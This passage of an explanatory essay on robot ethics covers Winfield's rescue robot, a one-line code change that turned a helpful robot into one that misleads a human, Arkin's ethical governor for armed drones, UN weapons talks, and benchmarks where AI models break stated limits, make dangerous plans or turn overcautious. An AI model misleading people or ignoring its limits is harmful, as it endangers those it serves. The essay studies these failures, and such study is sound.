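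A made-up example shows how this can keep A from saving either robot. Suppose A needs three seconds to get in front of either robot, and each robot is five seconds from the hole. If A heads for one and keeps going, it arrives with two seconds to spare. If it reverses every half-second, each move cancels the one before, and A is back where it started when the robots reach the hole.

The rescues surprised Winfield and colleagues more than the losses did. They attribute the rescues to noise, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot first, and A was already heading towards it when the engine detected danger to the other.

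### The rule, the procedure or the speed

The rule doesn't settle which of two people to save when both are in equal danger, but that gap doesn't explain why A saved nobody. A lifeguard with no instructions about which of two swimmers to help first will still swim to one of them. Each of A's decisions complied with the rule, since heading for H and heading for H2 were both rescue attempts. But the rule evaluated only the next action, and A failed because of the sequence of its actions.

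A lack of speed isn't a satisfying explanation either. A faster robot could dither and still save both people, as Winfield shows with a later demonstration in *Could we make a moral machine*, but its indecision would matter again if the two were a little closer to the edge. Faster computing might even make things worse, because some of A's lucky rescues depended on the half-second in which nothing made it reconsider.

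That leaves the choice procedure. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, agree that having no memory is a bad strategy in a balanced dilemma, but they say that remembering the first decision and sticking to it is "just as bad". It's hard to see why. A robot that never reconsidered would keep following H after H was safe, and could not have gone on to the second rescue in the three best runs. But a designer could avoid this by having the robot keep its target until that target is safe or out of reach, while still updating its predictions about where everyone is going. The robot could choose its first target at random. A reader of Winfield's blog made much the same suggestion by quoting the passage in which Asimov gives his later robots a random tie-break.

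The team deliberately left out a tie-break because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that such a rule should come from ethicists rather than engineers. This is a good reason for not deciding whether a child comes before an adult, but it doesn't justify having no procedure at all. Without one, the engineers have still decided what happens, and the result in 14 runs was one that no ethicist would recommend. The team had also foreseen the two-human case, since they set it up themselves. If a company sold a robot with this gap and two people died, its designers could not claim that nobody had thought of it.

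The experiment doesn't support Winfield's broad claim, made to the magazine Elektor, that the robot "should be able to cope with unknown situations" if its sensors are good enough. He reasoned that each simulation starts from the world as it is at that moment. But the team programmed the model of the arena in advance, and the paper says that A could not respond to changes in its environment, so it could not have coped if a second hole had appeared. Winfield added that a practical ethical robot was still a long way off.

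### One changed line

To rescue a person, a robot has to predict where she is going, what will hurt her and how she will react, and these predictions are just as useful for hurting her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much work it takes to turn a robot that protects people into one that harms them. They used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other played her assistant, which did know. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button itself, or point at either button.

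For each of these five actions, the assistant's software predicted where both robots would end up. It then calculated how desirable each robot's final position was:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button has *d* = 0 and *q* of about 0.08. A metre away, *q* is practically 1. The assistant took the action with the highest total value, and a single line of code determined what counted towards that total. That line used the human's *q* in the ethical version, the assistant's own *q* in the competitive version, and the negative of the human's *q* in the aggressive version.

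Suppose the human is already walking to the correct button. If the assistant does nothing, her *q* will be about 1, and if it points to the wrong button, her *q* will be about 0.08. The ethical assistant therefore leaves her alone. With the minus sign, the values become −1 and −0.08. Since −0.08 is higher, the assistant points her to the wrong button.

The robots behaved accordingly. The ethical assistant interfered only to wave the human away from the wrong button. The competitive one went to the correct button whatever she did, sometimes blocking her path. The aggressive one misdirected her when she was right and did nothing when she was wrong, and it never went to the correct button because it had nothing to gain there. The experiment shows that the code for a good robot and a bad one may differ by one character. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the "human" to obey any pointing, so the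 experiment can't show how easily real people would be misled.

Someone who inserts that minus sign deliberately is as clearly to blame as the roboticist in *The Naked Sun*, but adding one by accident is an ordinary programming mistake. The code would be identical in both cases, so investigators would have to find out who changed the line and why, which they couldn't learn from the robot's behaviour.

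In the conference version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) discuss how such changes could happen in practice. A manufacturer might build in subtle misconduct for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. If the robot's ethics are adjustable, a user or a support engineer might choose bad settings, on purpose or by mistake. Worst of all, hackers might alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Hard-coding the rules would prevent the bad settings but not the hacking. Encryption and checks with a secure server would help, but neither would stop an attacker determined enough to steal the keys.

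If the server check fails, the robot would shut down in the 2016 version of the paper and carry on without its ethical rules in the 2018 version. The second choice keeps a driverless car running, but it also lets anyone who can break the connection switch off the First Law.

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded in 2018 that these risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They argued that explicit rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable because its conduct depends on so few lines of code. Their experiments don't establish this, because they converted a robot with an ethical layer but never tried to convert one without it. A driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid them, and this ability can be misused even if nobody adds an ethical rule. Keeping the rule in a few lines also makes it easier to inspect.

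### What the proofs cover

Thirty-three runs can't show what a robot will do in the next one. Formal verification can provide stronger evidence, within limits. In model checking, the form used here, one program goes through every possible run of another and checks whether a stated property always holds.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine so that a model checker could handle it. They also replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

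The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because a human could fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot. They did prove that a human never fell in if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. In this small world the first human was always safe, but the second fell in with a probability of 71.9%, because the robot's first move, made before it could detect any danger, took it to a far corner on the wrong side of the hole.

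The proof therefore has little bearing on the 14 losses in the arena, where A failed because it wasted time turning back. A robot on the grid can't waste time this way, because it can reach any square in a single step.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling in, and the human or the robot colliding with something. In all 65,536 resulting cases, the engine selected an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. So the engine applies its priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives. But it can't check whether the predictions are true, and it looks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position from which every further action is bad.

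Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, later verified a decision module that ranks actions by all three of Asimov's Laws. The researchers chose the Laws because they are well known, not because they thought the Laws adequate. The module first compares two candidate actions by how far the human stays from danger. If they tie, it compares how close the robot gets to its objective, and if they tie again, how far the robot stays from danger. Two actions tie on human safety if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. In one test on Nao robots, the robot's own goal was a dangerous object. Nobody had ordered it to go there and no human was at risk, so it went to a safe object instead.

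A designer can still adjust such a robot through its thresholds. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for danger to the robot could make it more likely to protect itself, which recalls Speedy's strengthened Third Law. Here, though, the threshold can be inspected, and the module logs its reasoning for later investigators.

The researchers write that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but that they can show "its actions are taken for the right reasons". Even this result assumes that no two actions ever get exactly the same score. They also checked a translated model of the decision module, and for full assurance they recommend a tool that would work directly on the original code.

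The robot's predictions rest on further assumptions about people. In the simulation, the human walks in a straight line to some object, avoids collisions, and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. The last assumption fails for a maintenance worker who knows about the hole and has come to repair it. The robot would keep blocking her way even though the proof was still valid, much as the robots in "Little Lost Robot" kept dragging physicists out of harmless radiation.

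Verification still helps establish who is responsible. If the proof holds for the code running on the robot, investigators can rule out a failure of the decision module to follow its ranking. They can then concentrate on the things somebody chose, which are the sensors, the thresholds and the assumptions about people.

### A robot that cannot choose its ethics

Winfield has never suggested that the robot itself might be responsible. He told Elektor that people can choose whether to behave ethically, whereas "our simple robots can not choose". In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he calls the machine an "ethical zombie" because it behaves well only as a result of its programming. He also withdrew his remark that A "changes its mind" when it dithers, telling a reader of his blog that the robot changes its decision but has no mind to make up.

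In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that the responsibility to ensure that robots behave well "must always lie with human beings". This is convincing as a claim about whose job it is, but an undetectable fault in the tracking system could still have left A's designers blameless, as with the faulty heat sensor in the tea example. Responsibility for the dithering is much easier to judge, since the designers knew about the dilemma and could have resolved it.

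In the same article, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure. In the title of a 2025 talk, he said that people probably shouldn't build them. He still believed that his team had given the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, one that reasons about ethics instead of merely having safety built in. But he said that no such robots were in real-world use and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years. He considered the ethics of the people who make and use robots far more urgent. He appeared on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) to discuss new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

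## The ethical governor: the laws of war as constraints on an armed robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots to follow rules that governments and armies had already written, whereas Winfield's team made up the one rule its rescuing robot followed. The existing rules are the laws of war, which protect civilians, hospitals and surrendered soldiers, among others, and the rules of engagement, in which commanders state when their forces may or must shoot on a particular mission. Arkin developed the proposal in technical reports from 2007 onwards and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

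Its central part is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor is a logical filter, like the one in the tea example, between the software that proposes attacks and the weapon. It can block an attack or change the weapon and the point of release, but it never proposes an attack. Arkin's team built a prototype for a simulated drone with money from the US Army Research Office. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the conclusion of the 2007 report, where Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

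### The conditions for firing

Programmers turn each rule into a record that contains its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a plain-English description, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula for when it applies. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the drone has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term store.

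The governor then allows the drone to fire only if

*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₙ) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₘ) and *P*

*D* means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The *F*s are the prohibitions, and any one of them blocks the attack if it is true. The *O*s are the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and at least one must be true for the attack to go ahead. *P* means the governor has found a way of attacking that does not cause too much harm to bystanders. The check runs only while the mission is authorised, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility.

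The obligations are unusual in that even a lawful attack doesn't go ahead unless somebody's orders require it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is not a sufficient reason to kill, and that a written obligation makes it easier to assign responsibility, because one person formulated it and another accepted it. The same requirement removes the freedom a human soldier has to hold fire when shooting would be lawful, because the drone fires once the formula is true.

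*P* takes the most work. The laws of war allow some civilian deaths if the attackers don't aim at civilians and the harm is in proportion to the military gain. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the positions from which the drone could release it. It discards any position from which the attack would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful one. It then compares that harm with the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. It accepts no harm to bystanders at level 1, up to a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the harm is too great, the governor tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack. Arkin's team invented the scale and the weapon data for the demonstration.

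### A funeral and a taxi

One of the team's simulated scenes re-enacts a 2006 event in which, according to the Associated Press, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. While patrolling a zone where it is permitted to attack, the drone detects a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery. The team has programmed the drone's ordinary controller to attack every enemy it identifies, so the controller proposes an attack.

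The governor first turns the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into statements: the target is inside the zone, the drone has identified it, it is a gathering of fighters, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor then retrieves the active rules and checks the prohibitions. Both conditions of the rule on cultural property are true, so it blocks the attack without considering the obligations or the choice of weapon. The drone continues its patrol, and the planning software receives the name of the rule that blocked the attack.

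The verdict matches the US military's, but it depends on the place being a cemetery, not on the gathering being a funeral. If the mourners had gathered in an unmarked field, this prohibition would not have applied. The verdict also depends on somebody's decision that a cemetery is cultural property. The plain-English version of the rule lists historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and a cemetery is not obviously any of these. Whoever labelled the map decided that it counted, and so acted as the official who, in Hart's account, must take responsibility for deciding.

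In another scene the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy itself, and one rule obliges the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejects a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, and keeps searching until it finds one that spares both buildings. The bomb may still kill the people in the taxi, but the governor accepts this as a low amount of harm.

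In the team's data, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt bystanders up to 2,000 feet away. The drone also carries missiles, which have a 20% chance of success and can hurt bystanders up to 20 feet away. Because the search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes, it never reaches the missiles, which might have spared the taxi. An army could defend that choice, since a failed attack has drawbacks too. But a commander who reads only the rules would not find the choice, because it is built into the order of the search.

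### Surrender, civilians and expected harm

The governor handles one kind of gap safely. If the orders omit a situation in which the drone ought to fire, no obligation is true and the drone holds fire. But it could fire when it shouldn't if a prohibition is missing, or if the sensors fail to report the conditions that trigger a written one.

This could go wrong when an enemy surrenders. The governor's program includes an instruction to reclassify a surrendering target as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner, but it contains no method for recognising a surrender. Suppose a truck's crew stop the vehicle, climb out and spread their white shirts on the road. If the vision software has no label for this, the governor never receives the statement "the target has surrendered", so its logic still treats the prohibition as false and the obligation to attack convoys as true.

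To separate fighters from civilians, the drone assigns each target a class and a degree of certainty, and commanders set the minimum certainty before the mission. If they set it at 95% and the software's estimates are accurate, about five of every hundred people who only just pass as fighters will be civilians. The estimates are likely to be accurate only for people and places similar to those in the tests. A farmer who carries a rifle against thieves may look exactly like the fighters the designers had in mind. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate identification would become possible despite the confusion of battle.

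Estimating the harm requires facts that the drone may be unable to get, such as how many people are in the taxi. It also requires a judgement about how many of their lives the convoy is worth. The scale from 1 to 5 settles that judgement before anybody has seen the taxi. Like Winfield's consequence engine, the governor cannot check the descriptions it receives.

### What the operator signs

Arkin's design also includes a responsibility advisor, a program that runs before the mission and whenever somebody overrides the governor. It is meant to make clear who is responsible if an override leads to a crime, or if the robot does wrong unintentionally because somebody represented or applied the rules badly.

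The operator first enters her name, military ID number and the date of her latest training, which a server checks. She picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The advisor then displays the obligations one at a time in plain language, each followed by real cases from the news and the laws that apply to them. She has to confirm every obligation. The advisor next shows any prohibitions that have changed since she was trained. On the last screen she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

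Arkin and colleagues tested this with an experimenter who played an inexperienced user. In the cemetery scene, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. In a second scene, based on footage of a helicopter crew instructed to kill a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners. The test showed that the advisor displays the right text, but it could not show whether soldiers understand the text or behave differently after reading it, which the researchers left to later experiments.

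During the mission, an operator can reverse the governor's verdict in either direction:

| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| don't fire | no | the weapon can't fire |
| don't fire | yes | the weapon can fire |
| fire | no | the weapon fires |
| fire | yes | the weapon can't fire |

One person can stop an attack without explanation, but forcing one takes two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, who must each send a separate coded authorisation. The advisor first shows the operator every rule that the attack would break, with the reasoning, and she has to tick off each one. It then reports the override automatically to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the message to the lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues argue that an override makes the machine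 an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot, so the operators must accept all responsibility.

They allow such overrides because the philosopher Michael Walzer thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. But they write that leaving this option out may be wiser, so that the system can err only by not firing.

A program that follows the table literally could let the weapon fire after an operator has stopped an attack, because an override always reverses the governor's *current* verdict. For example, an operator might stop an attack on a convoy (the last row). The convoy then drives up to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, the second row now applies and the weapon can fire. The two-person check would prevent this if the software required it again at that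 moment. A stop command that always means "don't fire" would be simpler.

### A name is not a verdict

A typed name is very useful after an unlawful attack because it identifies at least one person who has to explain what happened. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had control and knowledge, and typing her name doesn't give her either.

The record of an override comes close to proving both, because it shows that two people read which law the attack would break and authorised it anyway. They can't claim that they weren't warned, though they may still have an excuse, for instance if they had good reason to think that the governor had misidentified a barracks as a hospital.

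An operator who overrode nothing is harder to blame. Suppose she accepts the obligation to attack enemy convoys and types her name, and the drone destroys a line of tractors carrying refugees because its software classified them as military vehicles. If she clicked through the screens without reading them, she resembles John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet. She is then at fault only for not knowing what was on the screens, and they contained nothing about tractors. If her superior had ordered her to fly the mission, she also may not have had much choice about accepting the obligation.

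Arkin and colleagues require the people who write the rules of engagement, those who translate them into code, and any developer who adds a constraint to accept responsibility along with the operator. An error in the translation can then be traced to the people who made it. Arkin and colleagues don't list the people who build the target-recognition software, although the refugees died because of an error in it.

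The reporting system covers overrides, but a commander who wants a doubtful attack to go ahead may not need one. Before the mission starts, he can rate the target 5 instead of 2, or lower the level of certainty required for identification. The governor then permits the attack, and the lawyers receive no override report. This is a problem for the whole idea of a governor, because the army it is supposed to restrain also chooses its settings.

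The advisor was partly a reply to two philosophers. Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could justly be held responsible for an autonomous robot's war crime, and Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that operators can't predict machines that learn. Arkin and colleagues reply to Matthias that the governor's rules are explicit, so anyone can inspect and correct them. One component may change the rules after experience, but never during a mission, and the operator must be told of any change before the next mission. They conclude that responsibility lies with the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because those people "controlled its beliefs".

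That is true of the rules, but much less true of the statements they apply to. Arkin and colleagues exclude opaque learning only from the ethical components, so a learned vision system could still supply the label "enemy convoy". The designers would have chosen the label without controlling when the robot applied it. Matthias's problem then returns one step earlier. Arkin and colleagues say it would be naive to think that the advisor solves every problem of responsibility.

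### Human soldiers as the standard

Arkin's standard for an armed robot is the conduct of human soldiers, who misjudge targets and sometimes commit crimes. He thinks that machines could eventually do better, though he does not promise that they will never do wrong. His most persuasive reason is that a robot does not need to defend itself. Soldiers who kill civilians often explain that they feared for their own lives, but designers can require a robot to risk destruction rather than shoot at somebody who may be harmless. Arkin and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee that armies will build robots this way.

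The standard is fair for deciding whether robots would save lives, since it would be odd to reject a weapon that killed half as many civilians just because it still killed some. But the comparison needs figures for both robots and human soldiers, and a simulated drone with invented weapon data can't provide them.

The argument also supports less autonomous systems. A pilot who flies a drone from another country is in no danger either, so she has no more need to shoot in self-defence than the robot does. Arkin and colleagues suggest that if an attack would break a rule, the governor could warn an operator in direct control and make her pull the trigger a second time. This keeps much of the benefit, and a person who has seen the target still decides on each attack.

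Arkin's standard measures only lives, and a lower death rate also does not settle who is responsible for the remaining deaths. A court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner. If a governed robot kills fewer prisoners but nobody deserves blame for those it does kill, people have to decide how much the lack of anyone to blame matters compared with the lives saved.

He could not say whether the Pentagon would ever use the design. He told Hyman that, in effect, "you just get little or no feedback" after handing in such a project, though officials kept talking to him.

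### Accountability in the United Nations talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. By December 2025 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had a provisional draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). According to the draft, "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would require states to ensure that individuals are accountable through a responsible chain of human command, and to investigate possible violations of the law.

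Parts of the draft resemble Arkin's design. Under the draft, states should give operators understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The draft also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. This prohibition would rule out some cases in which an operator accepts responsibility for conduct she can't predict.

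The claim that machines can't take over responsibility doesn't show that some person always deserves blame. States disagree about whether existing law leaves a gap in accountability. In The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the talks, said that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, while others, including Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient.

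The experts adopted their final report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, records den Bosch's summary, which lists measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements. But the final text is weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed.

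These deletions affect who can be held accountable for an attack. If a drone fires on a crew that has surrendered, investigators need records that show which label or rule led to the attack, and they may need to question the people who designed the software. At an earlier session, Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. The transcript of the last session shows that Türkiye put on record that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control of a weapon.

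The review conference had to decide what to do with the report. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November the member states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but gave the experts no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts are to recommend whether the instrument should become binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

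According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's members still decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep traceability out of the next text too. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the UN framework.

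## Stated limits and harmful orders: how AI models that direct robots perform

Arkin's governor would receive its facts as ready-made statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". An AI model that directs a robot instead receives a camera picture and a rule in ordinary language, and has to apply the rule to what the picture shows. Google DeepMind has measured how well models do this. Its benchmark ASIMOV-2.0, a standard set of test questions, checks among other things whether a model can keep to the physical limits of a particular robot.

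### Picking out what the robot may lift

In Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, the example is a two-armed robot with three written limits. Each arm can carry 10 kg, the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and it can't lift anything heavier. The model receives these limits, a picture, and a request to point to the objects that meet them. Suppose that the picture shows a garage containing these four objects, which are invented for illustration:

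| Object | Weight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Watering can, half full | 6 kg | lift with one arm |
| Sack of potatoes | 15 kg | lift with both arms |
| Bag of cement | 25 kg | leave it |
| Closed cardboard box | 5 kg or 30 kg | impossible to tell |

Before the model can make the simple comparison with 10 and 20, it has to find every object, recognise it and estimate its weight from its appearance. For the cement, it has to know how much such bags usually hold. It can't work out the weight of the closed box however much it knows, and the limits contain no instruction for an unknown weight.

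These limits leave far less to interpretation than "never harm a person" does. A limit in kilograms has almost none of the borderline cases that Hart called a rule's penumbra, so if models break such limits, vague wording is not the main reason.

Jindal and colleagues count a violation if any of the model's points lands on a forbidden object. A model that pointed to the can, the potatoes and the cement would fail, even though two of its three answers were right. A model that pointed to nothing would never commit a violation, so a low violation rate is good only if the robot still completes its tasks.

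### What the leading models got wrong

ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 written scenarios based on American hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. It also has 287 short AI-generated videos that test whether models notice a danger as it develops, and 164 pictures paired with a physical constraint. Human raters supplied the correct answers. The researchers dropped items the raters disagreed on too much, so the results apply only to fairly clear cases.

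GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at choosing the most likely injury in a written scenario from four options. Judging how an action would change the risk was harder, with a best score of 74%. In the tests with pictures, the tested models broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Many of the errors concerned the robot's gripper. In one example, the gripper is a simple clamp, and the robot must not lift anything that would immediately rotate out of it, as a hammer might if held by the end of its handle. All three leading models chose an unsafe place to grip the object in the picture. Jindal and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little about robot hardware.

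The models also recognised risks less reliably in videos than in text. The gap in accuracy was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then asked the models to identify the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds of the correct answer on average. An error of that size is impressively small for a model watching a video, but it is still longer than the 0.4 seconds or so that a cup takes to fall off a table.

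Smaller models did worse, and robots often need them because they respond quickly and can run on board. GPT-5-mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the risk. A buyer who reads that a model understands danger should ask whether the robot runs that model or a smaller one.

A model could read the picture correctly and still give the wrong answer. One robot had a sensitive gripper and was not allowed to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a smoking rope. The model wrote in its reasoning that the rope was forbidden, but then pointed to it because it had misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule. An investigator who saw only an arm reaching for the rope might have blamed the vision software.

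Longer reasoning before answering reduced violations, especially for the smaller models, although the GPT models didn't improve consistently between medium and high reasoning effort. Jindal and colleagues also further trained a robotics version of Gemini on just 200 pairs of pictures and constraints. The training examples had it list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before pointing. A second stage penalised it for pointing to anything forbidden. The trained model had the lowest violation rate in the comparison, and its reasoning was half as long.

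It also pointed about as accurately as before, so the training had not made it useless. But the researchers made the training and test pairs by the same method, so the improvement may be smaller in a real setting such as a garage.

### Asking a person when unsure

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark on 30 July, along with a new family of models. One of them, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and supervises a second model that turns pictures and instructions into movements. The benchmark measures whether the supervising model refuses unsafe calls from the second model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. It also covers monitoring the surroundings, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

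Neither announcement gives a score on ASIMOV-Agentic. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models on separate tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their trial, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody came close and resumed work when the area was clear. They also report that it identified when key events occurred in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

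Google DeepMind writes in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the stopping function is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot. *ARC* (2026) raises the related objection that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but can't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. DeepMind has since released another version of its models, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety.

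### Reasoning while the street moves

Extra reasoning helps with a photograph because the photograph stays the same while the model computes. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated city that kept changing while they computed. The models were OpenAI's Astra and Sol, Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet, and one each from Google, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceXAI. Each model was given the traffic rules in its instructions and had to direct a robot past pedestrians, vehicles and slippery patches to a destination. The robots arrived in 94.4% of runs, but only 0.7% of runs were free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations.

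For the most crowded version of the routes, the researchers compared this with a city that paused while the model computed. They also tried having the models reason more than they do by default.

| | City paused | City moving | City moving, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

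About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while a model was working out its next action. Real pedestrians would probably walk around a robot that had stopped to compute, so the simulation may exaggerate this danger. But collisions while the robots were moving also nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4 per run, which fits the idea that the robots were acting on outdated pictures. The instructions for the moving city also encouraged shorter moves, so timing wasn't the only difference between the two conditions.

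More reasoning slightly reduced collisions during movement, to 5.9, but the longer waits outweighed this benefit. Between medium and higher effort, Fable's response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while its progress per decision increased by 19 centimetres. By comparison, Winfield's robot in Bristol made a new prediction every half-second. A model that takes 50 seconds to apply a traffic rule correctly may still act on a signal that has since changed.

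### Good planners that make dangerous plans

Nobody can write down every limit. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to put down a knife because a child is nearby. Putting it on the table completes the task but leaves the knife within reach. The safe plan takes a few more steps: opening a drawer, putting the knife inside and closing it.

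Zhang and colleagues assembled 12,279 tasks like this one. They attached a condition, hidden from the model, to each dangerous action. For example, putting the knife on the table is dangerous if a child is near the table. An ordinary program then checked each plan against these conditions, so the verdicts didn't depend on another AI model.

In a test of 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of them, but its plans were dangerous for more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Among the 18 open-source models, the ability to plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size. The ability to avoid danger stayed between 38% and 57%, although the largest model was about 200 times the size of the smallest.

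Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying a model's scores for these two abilities gives a good estimate of how many tasks it completes safely. If a model makes a workable plan half the time and avoids danger half the time, it will complete about a quarter of its tasks safely and another quarter dangerously. If its planning becomes perfect but its caution stays the same, it will complete half safely and half dangerously. Its safety score will have doubled, but so will the number of dangerous plans that a robot could carry out.

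A large share of the tasks on which most models missed the danger involved privacy and social norms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Designers would also struggle to list these dangers in advance.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in closed loop, meaning the robot carried out its actions and the model saw the results. They set 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical robot arm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell there. In another, the robot moves a hot pan onto a board, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in her hands. The researchers counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, as harm.

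The tests covered three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Ten thirteenths rounds to the higher figure, so it probably comes from the 13 physical tasks, where a single task changes the rate by almost eight percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. But on the physical robot, some models became so cautious around real people that they struggled with tasks they had handled smoothly in simulation.

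### Orders to do harm

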